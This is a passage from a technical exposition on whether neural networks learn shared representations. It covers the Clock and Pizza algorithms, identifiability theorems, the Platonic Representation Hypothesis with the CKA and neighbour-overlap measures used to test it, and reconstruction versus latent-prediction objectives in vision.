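A network doesn't have to be disorderly to differ from another. Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and Jacob Andreas showed in 2023, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, that small transformers can learn two tidy but different algorithms for the same sum. The task was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do, so that 8 + 7 gives 3 on a 12-hour clock. (Their networks used 59 numbers instead of 12.)

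In both algorithms, the network represents each number a as a point on a circle, at an angle ωa, where ω is a fixed step. What they call the Clock algorithm adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa · cos ωb − sin ωa · sin ωb,

with a similar formula for the sine. Each possible answer c then gets the score cos ω(a + b − c), which is highest for the right one.

The Pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two points, which needs no multiplication. The horizontal coordinate of the average is

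½(cos ωa + cos ωb) = cos[ω(a − b)/2] · cos[ω(a + b)/2],

and the vertical one has the same form with a sine in the last factor. The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre that points to half the sum. For 8 and 7 it points to half past seven, and doubling that angle gives 15, which is 3 o'clock. A feed-forward layer can do the doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

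The factor cos[ω(a − b)/2] makes the Pizza algorithm weak when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the midpoint of 8 and 2 is the centre, which has no direction. A network can cover such cases by using several circles with different steps, but its scores still depend on how far apart a and b are. The Clock algorithm's scores don't, and Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell which algorithm a network had learned. They couldn't have told from the circles alone, since both algorithms use them.

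Even with the same training data, a network's architecture strongly influenced which algorithm it learned. Attention can multiply information from two tokens, because the attention weights depend on one and apply to the other. Networks with ordinary attention could learn the Clock algorithm, while a network whose attention was fixed to weight every token equally learned the Pizza algorithm. As the researchers varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, the algorithm that networks tended to learn changed abruptly at certain points. Small changes to the settings or the random starting weights could also affect the result, and some networks ran several algorithms in parallel.

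The orbit models could also solve their task in two ways, by fitting an ellipse or by computing a force, but each solution corresponded to a different description of the planets. Clock and Pizza imply the same thing about addition. Finding either one shows that the network adds, but not that another network must add in the same way.

The regularisation method of Sheppard and colleagues also helped networks find a general algorithm sooner. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of all problems in division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around at 97. Small networks typically memorise their training problems first and begin to solve new ones only much later, a delay known as grokking. With weight decay, a standard method that keeps weights small, the median network reached 99% accuracy on new problems after 98,000 steps. Adding the compression term for attention patterns reduced this to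 8,000 steps.

This supports the idea that regular internal patterns and general solutions occur together, but it doesn't show that the method repairs fracture. In one version, a compressing network with untrained random weights still reduced the time to 33,000 steps, so part of the benefit may come from restricting the activations to fewer dimensions. The researchers also don't report which algorithm their networks learned, so the extra term may favour regularity in general without favouring one regular solution over another.

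### Equally useful features, unequally represented

Networks can also devote much more of their internal representation to one feature than to another that matters just as much for the task. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Andrew Lampinen, Stephanie Chan and Katherine Hermann (2024) trained networks to output several facts about each input. The facts had the same role in the task, but some were harder to compute. A simple fact might be whether one part of the input is on, and a harder one might be whether an odd number of parts are on.

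The networks learned to give all the answers equally well, but simple features accounted for more of the variation in their activations than complex ones did. Features learned earlier also accounted for more than those learned later. In transformers that gave their answers one after another, features for earlier answers tended to account for more as well. None of these differences reflects how important a feature is to the task.

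For example, suppose a network stores two independent facts, e and h, each with value +1 or −1, as z₁ = 3e and z₂ = h. It can output both perfectly by dividing z₁ by 3 and copying z₂. But z₁ has nine times the variance of z₂, so e accounts for 90% of the total variation. Anyone who examines only the main direction of variation will find e and miss h. Comparing two networks by the distances between their activations will also mostly reflect how they represent e.

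The imbalance can also affect later training. When a new linear layer is trained on these activations, gradient descent changes each of its weights in proportion to the activation it multiplies. Other things being equal, z₁'s contribution to the output therefore grows nine times as fast as z₂'s. This may be one reason a fine-tuned network does not use information that its activations demonstrably contain, as happened with the Othello networks in Vafa's inductive bias probe, though nobody has tested this explanation for those networks.

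### Why unlabelled data alone aren't enough

Mathematicians have studied when data determine the hidden variables that produced them. They call the variables identifiable if every model that fits the data perfectly must recover them, up to changes specified in advance, such as relabelling or a linear transformation. In the best-known result, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that if independent hidden variables pass through an unknown nonlinear function, their independence is not enough to recover them from the output.

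Suppose that pictures of a ball vary in brightness z₁ and size z₂, which are independent and each follow a standard bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate these coordinates by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

The new variables are also independent and follow the same bell curves. A model that uses u₁ and u₂ can convert them back into brightness and size before drawing the ball, so it produces the same pictures with the same probabilities. The pictures therefore give no reason to prefer "brightness" and "size" to "bright and large" and "large but dim".

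A linear probe could undo this rotation, but it can't undo one that turns each point by an angle that depends on its distance r from the centre, say 180 degrees times r. The distribution still doesn't change, because every point stays at the same distance from the centre and the bell curves look the same in all directions. For balls of average size (z₂ = 0), brightness values of 0, 1 and 2 now correspond to the points (0, 0), (−1, 0) and (2, 0). No weighted sum of these coordinates, even with a constant added, gives the brightness. For variables with other continuous distributions, one can stretch each into a bell curve, rotate, and reverse the stretching.

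*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this for methods that try to find separate factors in unlabelled data. Any set of independent continuous variables has infinitely many alternative codes that have the same distribution but mix every true variable into every coordinate. The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

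The theorem allows a network to find brightness and size, but only if something other than the fit to the data selects them. This could be a restriction on the function that produces the pictures, a training procedure that prefers some codes, or extra information such as when each picture was taken.

### What next-token prediction fixes

Next-token prediction supplies extra information because the network has to give probabilities for one part of the data given another. Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Diederik Kingma proved in 2021 that, for networks with the usual kind of output layer, this information can determine the final vector up to a linear transformation.

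A language model with final vector h and an output vector w_y for each token y gives that token a probability proportional to exp(h·w_y). If one compares y with some fixed token r, the sum over the vocabulary cancels:

log p(y) − log p(r) = h · (w_y − w_r).

Now take a second network with vectors h′ and w′ of the same length d. If it gives exactly the same probabilities after every context, then

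h · (w_y − w_r) = h′ · (w′_y − w′_r)

for every token and context. Choose d tokens for which the differences w_y − w_r point in d independent directions, and do likewise for the second network. These d equations determine h completely from h′, and the solution is

h = A h′,

with the same matrix A for every context. Anything a linear probe can read from one network's final vector, another linear probe can read from the other's. The assumption about independent directions is called diversity, and is plausible for large language models because they have far more tokens than dimensions (about 65 times as many in MiniMax's model).

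But the theorem covers only the final vector. Two networks with the same final vectors may compute them in entirely different ways, as the Clock and Pizza networks could. If two contexts have the same next-token odds, the equations make their final vectors the same, so any information needed only for later tokens must be elsewhere in the network. The theorem therefore can't explain why a transformer would hold a full belief state, which has to distinguish such contexts.

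Real networks also don't match each other's probabilities exactly. Beatrix Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that two models can predict almost the same distributions, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and still have very different representations. For example, if one model gives a rare token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the difference adds less than 0.00001 nats to the loss. But the equations above use the logarithms of the probabilities, which differ by 6.9, so the vectors can be very different.

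### From vectors to concepts

Roeder's theorem relates one network to another and leaves open whether either vector has anything to do with the source of the text. Yuhang Liu and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, make that connection by assuming that hidden, discrete concepts generate the text. Under their conditions, the final vector is approximately

h ≈ A · log p(c | context) + b,

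where the logarithm stands for a list with one entry for each possible combination c of concepts. In other words, the network represents how probable each combination is after the text so far, up to a linear map. They also report tests on simulated data and on the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families of language models that are consistent with this.

This gives a reason why linear probes so often work, but it depends on two demanding conditions. Diversity must hold, and the context must leave little doubt about the concepts. Without the second condition, the probability of a token is a sum over several possible concepts, and the logarithm of a sum isn't a weighted sum of logarithms. Ordinary text often leaves a great deal of doubt. The unknown matrix A can also mix all the concepts in every coordinate, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a separate unit for each concept and doesn't identify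 which human concepts are the right ones.

### Several tasks and a preference for simple functions

Tianren Zhang, Guanyu Chen and Feng Chen recover the variables themselves in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, presented at ICML 2025. They consider hidden variables that are each +1 or −1, and a network that solves several tasks from one shared representation. They assume that training tends to produce representations from which the tasks are simple to compute. A function counts as simple if its degree is low. Any function of these variables can be written as a weighted sum of their products, and its degree is the largest number of variables in any one product.

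A small example shows how the tasks can determine the code. One network stores the hidden variables a, b and c directly, and another stores a, ab and c. The second code loses no information, because b can be recovered as a · ab. The table gives the degree of six tasks in each code.

| Task | Stored variables a, b, c | Stored variables a, ab, c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 2 |
| c | 1 | 1 |
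| ab | 2 | 1 |
| ac | 2 | 2 |
| bc | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **9** | **10** |

If the only task were ab, the code with ab would be simpler. Over all six tasks, the true variables have the lower total degree, so a learner that minimises it would learn them rather than the code with ab. Changing their signs or order doesn't change the total, so the tasks can't determine either. Zhang and colleagues prove, under more general assumptions, that a preference for low degree recovers the hidden variables even if the tasks are complicated functions of them.

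The result in this example depends on the choice of tasks. Adding abc, which has degree 3 in the true variables and 2 in the other code, brings both totals to 12 and removes the preference. The tasks must therefore tend to be simpler in the true variables than in the alternatives. That seems reasonable for many everyday questions, but people don't write web pages to meet this condition. The data must also determine the hidden variables, but a text or a photograph usually leaves out much of what produced it.

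The assumption about simplicity is even harder to check. Zhang and colleagues found that recovery depends on the architecture, because a function that is simple for one kind of network can be complicated for another. Gradient descent often learns simple features first, as Lampinen's group saw. In the skull network, though, it produced an irregular patchwork, even though a far more compact solution existed in the same layout. Zhang's theorem doesn't cover the skull network, because that case has one picture and real-valued coordinates, but the case still shows that we can't assume the preference for simplicity that the theorem requires. Experiments on several tasks over one world can test more directly whether additional tasks supply what a single task lacks.

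## Do different tasks and kinds of data lead to the same representation?

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) ran experiments of this kind on a small, fully known world consisting of the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. Each city has an arbitrary code, and small transformers learn to complete strings such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", which gives the distance between two cities. The six other tasks include finding the area of a triangle with cities at its corners and determining whether two lines between cities cross. The transformers never receive the coordinates, but the coordinates determine every answer.

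### Seven tasks and one map

Park first trained separate networks on each task. In networks that learned distances, the activations for the cities lay along thin threads. Learning angles produced a two-dimensional surface, and learning compass directions produced scattered fragments. These shapes were fairly consistent across random starting weights. A linear probe could read the cities' coordinates from most of the networks, so very different arrangements contained the same map. The probe alone would not have revealed the differences, because it uses only the directions in activation space that carry the coordinates.

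To compare whole representations, Park used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how far two networks agree about which inputs are alike. One takes a network's vectors for n inputs, subtracts their average, and multiplies every vector by every other. This gives an n by n table K of dot products, in which similar inputs have large positive entries. The other network gives a table L for the same inputs, and

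CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where each sum covers the whole table. The score is 1 if the tables are the same up to scale. Rotating a network's activations doesn't change their dot products, so it doesn't change the score either.

CKA scores varied a good deal between networks trained on different tasks, and even between those trained on the same task from different starting weights. Networks trained on the distance task were especially unlike the others. When Park trained each network on two tasks, the scores rose, even between networks with no task in common. Scores averaged about 0.85 in the later layers for networks that had learned two or three tasks. Better performance doesn't explain the rise, because nearly all the single-task networks had also learned their tasks well. In a network trained on all seven tasks, the main directions of variation showed a recognisable world map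 without any probe.

These results fit the idea behind Zhang's theorem, that additional tasks rule out representations that work for only one task. Park's result shows that different tasks about one hidden map can lead to similar representations. But all seven tasks are geometric and all the networks have the same architecture, so the result doesn't show that networks trained on different kinds of data would learn the same map.

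### Adding cities to the map

Park then tested whether the seven-task network could learn about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, which Park called Atlantis. Park fine-tuned the network on questions about these cities from a single task, mixed with some of the original data to prevent forgetting. If every task drew on one shared map, learning the new cities' positions through one task should have been enough for all seven. Training on angles improved the network's answers about Atlantis across the other tasks, but after training on distances, the network could use the new cities only in distance questions.

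Park also fine-tuned the network on all 21 pairs of tasks, expecting each pair to work about as well as the better of its two tasks did alone, but pairs that included distance did worse. Park trained a probe on the original cities and used it to locate the Atlantis cities. Its errors were nearly ten times larger when the fine-tuning had included distance questions. A network trained on Atlantis from the start placed these cities as accurately as any others, so their location in the ocean didn't cause the errors.

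Park suggests that training on distances stores the new cities in parts of activation space that the other tasks don't use. The evidence is a correlation that depends heavily on one unusual task, and Park doesn't identify the mechanism. Still, even when two tasks share a map after joint training, what the network later learns from one may not carry over to the other.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

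In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the much broader claim that networks trained with different objectives on different data, including images and text, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects on a wall. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the representation that networks supposedly approach is a model of the objects that cast them.

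Huh and colleagues propose three causes:

- **More tasks.** Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, so networks trained on broader data have fewer options.
- **More capacity.** If one representation is best for a training task, larger networks are more likely to come close to it.
- **Simplicity.** Deep networks tend towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with size.

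Park's experiments support the first cause in one setting. The second requires a single best representation, but several can be equally good by the same loss, as with the Clock and Pizza algorithms for addition. The third is also uncertain, since the network that Kumar's group trained by gradient descent to reproduce an image of a skull was irregular inside, although a far more regular one was possible.

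Among 78 vision models (61 convolutional networks and 17 vision transformers), those that did well on more of 19 image-classification tasks had representations more like one another's. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then compared which items each model represented as similar. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its similarities matched those of the vision models.

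Huh and colleagues compared language and vision models by checking whether each item had the same nearest neighbours in both. They chose this measure over CKA, which had shown only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They argued that CKA is too strict because it requires models to match on how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. The highest score between a language model and a vision model was 0.16 out of a possible 1. They leave open whether this score means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with major differences.

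### Two measures on five items

Neighbour overlap, also called mutual k-nearest neighbours, is the fraction of an item's k nearest neighbours in one network that are also among its k nearest neighbours in the other, averaged over all items. For example, suppose a vision network and a language network each represent five items as positions on a line, and k is 2.

| Item | Position (vision) | Position (language) | Two nearest (vision) | Two nearest (language) | In both |
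|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 3 | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 |
| Wolf | 1 | 0 | dog, cat | cat, dog | 2 |
| Cat | 3 | 2 | wolf, dog | dog, wolf | 2 |
| Car | 10 | 10 | lorry, cat | lorry, dog | 1 |
| Lorry | 12 | 12 | car, cat | car, dog | 1 |

The networks share 8 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.8. Unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.5 here. If k is 1, only the car and the lorry have the same nearest neighbour in both networks. The score then falls to 0.4, and the average for unrelated networks falls to 0.25.

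CKA for these networks is about 0.91. With one number per item, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two sets of positions. It is high here because both networks have a large gap between animals and vehicles, which accounts for most of the variation. But CKA can also be stricter than a comparison of neighbours, because stretching some distances more than others can lower it without changing any item's neighbours.

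Huh and colleagues measured what share of an item's ten nearest neighbours, among 1,024 items, two models had in common. Chance would give about 0.01. Their best score, 0.16, is far above that, but it means that on average more than eight of the ten neighbours differed.

### Correcting for chance

Larger models can also appear more similar for reasons unrelated to their content. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. First, when vectors have many dimensions and there are few inputs, some patterns match by chance. For unrelated vectors of d independent numbers and n inputs, CKA is roughly d/n if d is much smaller than n, so two unrelated networks with 100 independent numbers per vector would score about 0.1 on 1,000 inputs. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest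 score, so deeper models have more chances to get a high one.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the pairing, so that pictures no longer go with their own captions, and compute the highest score each time. They set a threshold c that shuffled data rarely exceed and rescale the real score s:

calibrated score = (s − c) / (1 − c), or 0 if s is below c.

After this correction, CKA and other global measures no longer increased much with model size. Neighbour overlap still increased, but the distances to those neighbours differed between models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on which items are close to each other.

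Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove the global trend. The problem comes from taking the maximum over layers. Suppose a model's best-matching layer scores 0.6 and would score 0.2 on shuffled pairs, while an unrelated layer with more varied activations scores 0.5 on shuffled pairs. The correction uses 0.5 as the threshold for the whole model, which leaves a calibrated score of 0.2. Correcting the best layer by its own chance level would give 0.5. If larger models have more layers with high chance scores, the correction lowers their scores more.

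In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, this correction changed the measured trend in CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from each model's activations alone, without comparing models. The trend kept its original direction when they instead corrected CKA at one fixed layer, in the middle or at the end of the model, and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had. Gröger and colleagues were right that raw scores can't be trusted, but the loss of the trend after their correction doesn't rule out global convergence.

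### Which items are close, and how close?

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) examines which of these two differences matters.

For a global measure that ignores distances, they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. In the example above, the vision network's tree links dog to wolf, wolf to cat, cat to car, and car to lorry. The language network's tree links wolf to cat, cat to dog, dog to car, and car to lorry. Two of the four links are the same, so the overlap is 0.5. To bring distances back in, You and colleagues gave each shared link or neighbour the weight

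exp(−|log(a/b)| / τ),

where a and b are the distances in the two networks after rescaling, and a smaller τ demands closer agreement.

After Gröger's correction, both neighbour overlap and tree overlap generally rose with model capability. You and colleagues found that both scores fell and the upward trends flattened as they made τ smaller, from which they conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on exact distances. Some of the fall in scores is inevitable, because a small τ heavily penalises even small differences in distance. If two distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1 but only 0.00007 when τ is 0.01. The flatter trends are therefore more informative than the low scores.

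Tree overlap is also weaker evidence for global agreement than it looks, because it mostly repeats the local measure. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those shared by the vision and language models they studied. The models shared more of the other links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that the number of these grows with model size.

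In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer an explanation of why networks would agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They model each item's vector as a weighted sum of directions for its attributes, plus noise. A dog might have the attributes "animal", "furry" and "pet". In their model, every network has the same list of attributes for each item but may give them different weights and directions. Items that share many attributes are then close together in every good network, while the exact distances depend on each network's weights.

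Two of their findings support this model. When they broke activations down into sparse features, the features often agreed more across models than the original activations did. Representations of common words also agreed more than those of rare words. This pattern was consistent with noise that, like ordinary sampling error, shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency. But the model assumes a common list of attributes, so it can't explain where that list comes from.

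### Closer neighbours in larger collections

In a collection of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are roughly the closest 1%, and they may not be very similar to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with far larger collections, using the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama.

| Neighbours compared | Overlap among 1,024 items | Overlap among 15 million items |
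|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

In a large collection, the picture nearest to a photograph of a car may show another car from the same angle, while the nearest caption may mention the same make of car. Both matches are reasonable, but they are different items. Agreement between two vision models or between two language models held up much better in the same large collections, with scores between 0.35 and 0.62. When Koepke and colleagues increased k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, so that it always covered 1% of the collection, the agreement between text and images stayed stable.

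Shi and colleagues point out that keeping k fixed in a larger collection compares models over shorter distances, which accounts for at least part of the collapse. Koepke and colleagues describe the effect similarly, so the dispute is mainly about what counts as convergence. Two networks with the same representation would agree at every scale. The collapse is good evidence against the strong claim that networks learn the same representation, but they still agree on broad categories.

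A second set of tests, on ImageNet's labelled images with detailed captions, supports the same conclusion. Koepke and colleagues compared the agreement between vision and language models with the agreement between vision models. The first was 83 to 92% of the second when measured with CKA, but only 51 to 58% with a measure that ranks all the pairwise distances. The agreement was highest when they kept only the three main directions of variation, and it fell as they added more.

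Koepke and colleagues also tested the original trend on newer language models, 55 in all. Among models better than those in the original study, higher scores on tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic did not come with the predicted increase in agreement with DINOv2 vision models. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by how well the models predicted text or completed everyday descriptions. These newer comparisons all used DINOv2, so they don't rule out further convergence if vision models improve too.

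### Similar representations and different answers

Usama and Chang (2026) asked in *Convergence Without Understanding* whether language models with similar representations also reason alike. They gave 800 questions to 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights and recorded the activations at the last token of each question.

| Comparison | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Trained models | 0.612 |
| Untrained models with random weights | 0.864 |
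| Questions that most models got wrong | 0.897 |
| Questions that most models got right | 0.830 |
| Layers before a probe could predict a correct answer | 0.875 |
| Layers after that point | 0.274 |

Untrained networks have learned nothing about the world, so their high score shows that CKA alone is poor evidence of a shared world model. The score is probably high because random weights preserve similarities already present in the input. Two questions with many words in common can produce similar activations in any network that mixes the words together. The similarity between Park's networks can't come from the input in this way, because the city codes are arbitrary. Networks that failed to learn the line-crossing task when trained on it alone had a CKA near zero, so architecture alone can't explain the CKA of 0.85 between Park's successful networks.

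The higher similarity on difficult questions is surprising if models converge by representing reality correctly. Neighbour overlap was also higher on difficult questions (0.645, against 0.584 on easy ones), but the pattern did not hold in every subject. In school mathematics, similarity was higher on easy questions (0.89) than on hard ones (0.76). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work similarly, but they acknowledge that they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

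Usama and Chang conclude that models share how they process a question but not how they reach an answer. The drop from 0.875 to 0.274 fits this, but it could also arise because late layers prepare each model's own output tokens, which differ between models. Usama and Chang also trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied the probe to another model. It was right 66% of the time, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. Removing the directions the probe used changed only 1.5 to 5.5% of answers. Because the probe had found so little, this is weak evidence about whether models reason with the information they share.

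None of these CKA scores is corrected for chance agreement, which is high when there are far fewer questions than values in each vector. That is the case here, with 201 hard and 224 easy questions, so the differences between the scores are more informative than their absolute values.

### What would convergence be evidence of?

Two networks could agree because they learn from a common world, but also because they share an architecture. A shared architecture can't fully explain the agreement among vision models, since Huh and colleagues included both convolutional networks and transformers. Comparing the results with those for shuffled pictures and captions also removes agreement that doesn't depend on the right pairing, and some overlap between the networks' nearest neighbours remains.

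Shared training data is harder to rule out as an explanation for the agreement. Language models learn from much of the same web text, and Koepke and colleagues expect some agreement on broad categories simply because image and text collections from the internet overlap. Bangachev's result for common words suggests that networks agree more where they have more data, but the cause could be either shared documents or separate documents about the same things. Researchers could test whether shared documents matter by training networks on collections that have no documents, sources or authors in common and comparing the networks on new material.

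Images and text also both reflect human choices. People decide what to photograph, usually put it in the middle of the picture, and write captions about what they find worth mentioning. Two networks could develop similar representations by learning these habits, or by learning a misconception that appears in both pictures and texts. The representations in CLIP models, which learn from pictures with captions, were more similar to those in language models than other vision models' representations were, and this similarity fell after further training to classify images. Language supervision therefore accounts for part of the similarity in CLIP models, though vision models trained without text also had some similarity to language models.

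Huh and colleagues give a mathematical argument that networks trained on pictures and text can learn the same representation because both kinds of data describe a common world. They imagine a sequence of events, each with exactly one picture and one description. The pictures of any two events therefore appear close together as often as the events do, and so do their descriptions. A certain kind of network learns vectors whose dot products match the logarithmic measure of co-occurrence used for the names of months. Under these assumptions, a network trained on the pictures and one trained on the descriptions learn the same similarities between events.

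But this argument depends mostly on the assumption that each event has one picture and one description. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that this assumption makes the statistics identical in every kind of data from the start. It also objects that a table of how often events occur together isn't itself a representation, so representations couldn't converge to it. Real pictures and sentences also leave out different things. Huh and colleagues give the examples of watching a total solar eclipse, which words can't fully convey, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to put into a picture. They expect the information shared by both kinds of data to limit how closely the representations agree.

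Even perfect agreement between networks wouldn't establish what they represent. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply a problem the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. If a state usually occurs when someone sees a dog but also when they see a horse in poor light, its causes alone don't determine whether it represents dogs or "dogs, or horses in poor light". Two networks could share such a state and have identical tables of similarities, and this still wouldn't determine which of the two it represents. Landau and Keren argue that what a state represents depends on what the rest of the system does with it, so identifying it requires looking at how the state contributes to success and failure on particular tasks.

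Connecting two networks gives some evidence of this kind. Merullo and colleagues, cited by Huh and colleagues, found that a single linear map from a vision model into a language model was enough for the language model to describe pictures and answer questions about them well. But the researchers had to train the map, so its success doesn't mean that the two models had arrived at the same representation by themselves.

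## What does reproducing images and video teach, and what does it leave out?

A photograph records the exact shade of a wall and the position of every leaf, which few captions mention. A network that reproduces photographs has to encode such details along with the objects people care about. If it can't encode everything, the training loss determines what it drops, and squared pixel error favours keeping whatever varies most.

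### What a one-number code keeps

Suppose pictures differ in two independent ways. Background brightness, b, has a mean of 0 and a variance of 9. The object, o, is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, with a variance of 1. The variances would have this 9 to 1 ratio if the background covered 90 pixels, the object covered ten, and both changed each pixel equally strongly. A linear network must compress each picture into one number and then restore b and o from it. The table shows how much of each variance it fails to restore.

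| What the code stores | Error in background | Error in object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| o | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| b + o | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The total is lowest when the code stores only the background. The restored pictures look nearly right, but a classifier that receives the code can do no better than chance at telling cats from dogs. In general, a linear network that stores K numbers keeps the K principal components with the highest variance. A nonlinear network can store more information in each number, but a similar trade-off applies when its capacity is limited.

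With a second number, the network can store the object too, but it will learn it late. If the same weight w reads a variable with variance v and later restores it, each step of gradient descent changes w in proportion to

v · w(1 − w²).

The weight for the object therefore takes about nine times as many steps to grow as the weight for the background when both start from the same small value.

Balestriero and LeCun (2024) set out this argument in full in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* and tested it on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. They made one version from the images' highest-variance components, which held 90% of the pixel variance, and another from the lowest-variance components, which held 20%. A network trained to classify the first version reached 45% accuracy, and one trained on the second reached 55%.

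The paper's title overstates this result, since guessing among 200 classes would give only 0.5% accuracy. The experiment does show that much of what distinguishes the classes has little effect on pixel error. But the two versions overlap, since their shares of the variance add up to 110%, and the second almost certainly contains many more components, so the experiment doesn't show that a single low-variance component is more useful than a single high-variance one. Balestriero and LeCun also trained autoencoders, which learned the high-variance components first and the low-variance ones much later.

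The mismatch between reconstruction and classification also depends on the images. In the linear theory, the two tasks needed much the same information when images had no background, but the overlap shrank when images had backgrounds, had higher resolution or were sorted into finer classes.

A network with enough capacity can store both kinds of information, but training on pixel error does little to make it do so. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on photographs from ten classes, and gave one of each pair an extra training signal from the labels. Both could reach the same reconstruction error, even on new pictures, but the accuracy of a classifier using their codes ranged from 50% to almost 90%. As with the two skull networks, the autoencoders could match in output and still differ inside.

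### Why hiding patches helps and adding noise doesn't

Denoising changes the task by corrupting the input, but not every kind of corruption changes what the network keeps. Suppose that random noise adds a variance of a to both the background and the object, and the network has to restore the clean values. Storing a variable with variance v now reduces the expected error by

v² / (v + a).

If a is 9, storing the background saves 81/18 = 4.5, while storing the object saves only 1/10 = 0.1. Storing the background saves more at any noise level. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, for linear networks, adding Gaussian noise equally in all directions makes no difference to a classifier trained on the code, regardless of the classes.

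A masked autoencoder cuts an image into patches and hides, say, 75% of them. Its encoder, a transformer, processes only the visible patches. A smaller decoder takes the encoder's output, along with placeholders for the hidden patches, and predicts the hidden patches' pixels. The loss measures error only on the hidden patches.

A glint on a window might greatly change one patch and leave the others unchanged. The network only has to predict that patch when it is hidden, and then nothing else in the picture reveals the glint, so storing the glint never reduces the loss. Whether an animal is a cat or a dog affects many patches. If it affects eight, and each has a 75% chance of being hidden, the chance that all eight are hidden is 0.75⁸, or about 10%, so there is usually a visible patch that can help the network predict the hidden ones.

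Masking thus encourages the network to keep information that connects different parts of a picture. But background brightness also affects many patches, so masking doesn't remove the background from the code. This may be one reason the benefit varies. In Balestriero and LeCun's calculations, masking brought reconstruction closer to classification for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. For Arabic digits, where the two tasks already agreed well, larger masked patches reduced that agreement.

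Still, Balestriero and LeCun report that masking raised the accuracy of autoencoders on ImageNet from about 50% to 74%. They also note that masked autoencoders were still improving after 1,600 passes through the data, as we would expect if they learn useful low-variance features late.

### Predicting vectors instead of pixels

Latent prediction avoids pixel error altogether. An encoder f turns the visible part of an image into a vector, and a predictor g uses that vector to predict another one, which a second encoder f̄ computes from the hidden part. The loss is the distance between

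g(f(visible part)) and f̄(hidden part).

Other methods make two altered copies of the same image, called views, for instance by cropping it differently or changing its colours, and train the encoder to give both views similar vectors. Neither loss requires the vectors to contain details that are hard to predict.

Both losses need some protection against collapse, in which every image gets the same vector. Some methods push the vectors of different images apart. Others require each number in the vector to vary across images and to be uncorrelated with the rest. A third approach turns f̄ into a slowly changing copy of f. After each training step,

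weights of f̄ ← α · (weights of f̄) + (1 − α) · (weights of f),

with α close to 1, and the gradient never passes through f̄. A constant vector would still give a perfect score under this scheme, but in practice training usually doesn't end up there.

In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) worked out when latent prediction should beat reconstruction in linear networks. They prevented collapse by requiring the learned variables to have equal variances and no correlations. This removes the background's main advantage, its high variance, because the network has to rescale every variable it keeps to the same variance. The network instead selects variables by how well they agree between the two views.

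The table applies their formulas to two invented cases. Here v is a variable's variance in the data, and a is the variance that the alterations add. The network can store only one variable. Trained by reconstruction, it keeps the variable that reduces the error most, while with latent prediction it keeps the one with the highest agreement.

| Case | Variable | v | a | Error saved, v²/(v + a) | Agreement, v/(v + a) |
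|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Background brightness | 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Object | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Faint texture | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
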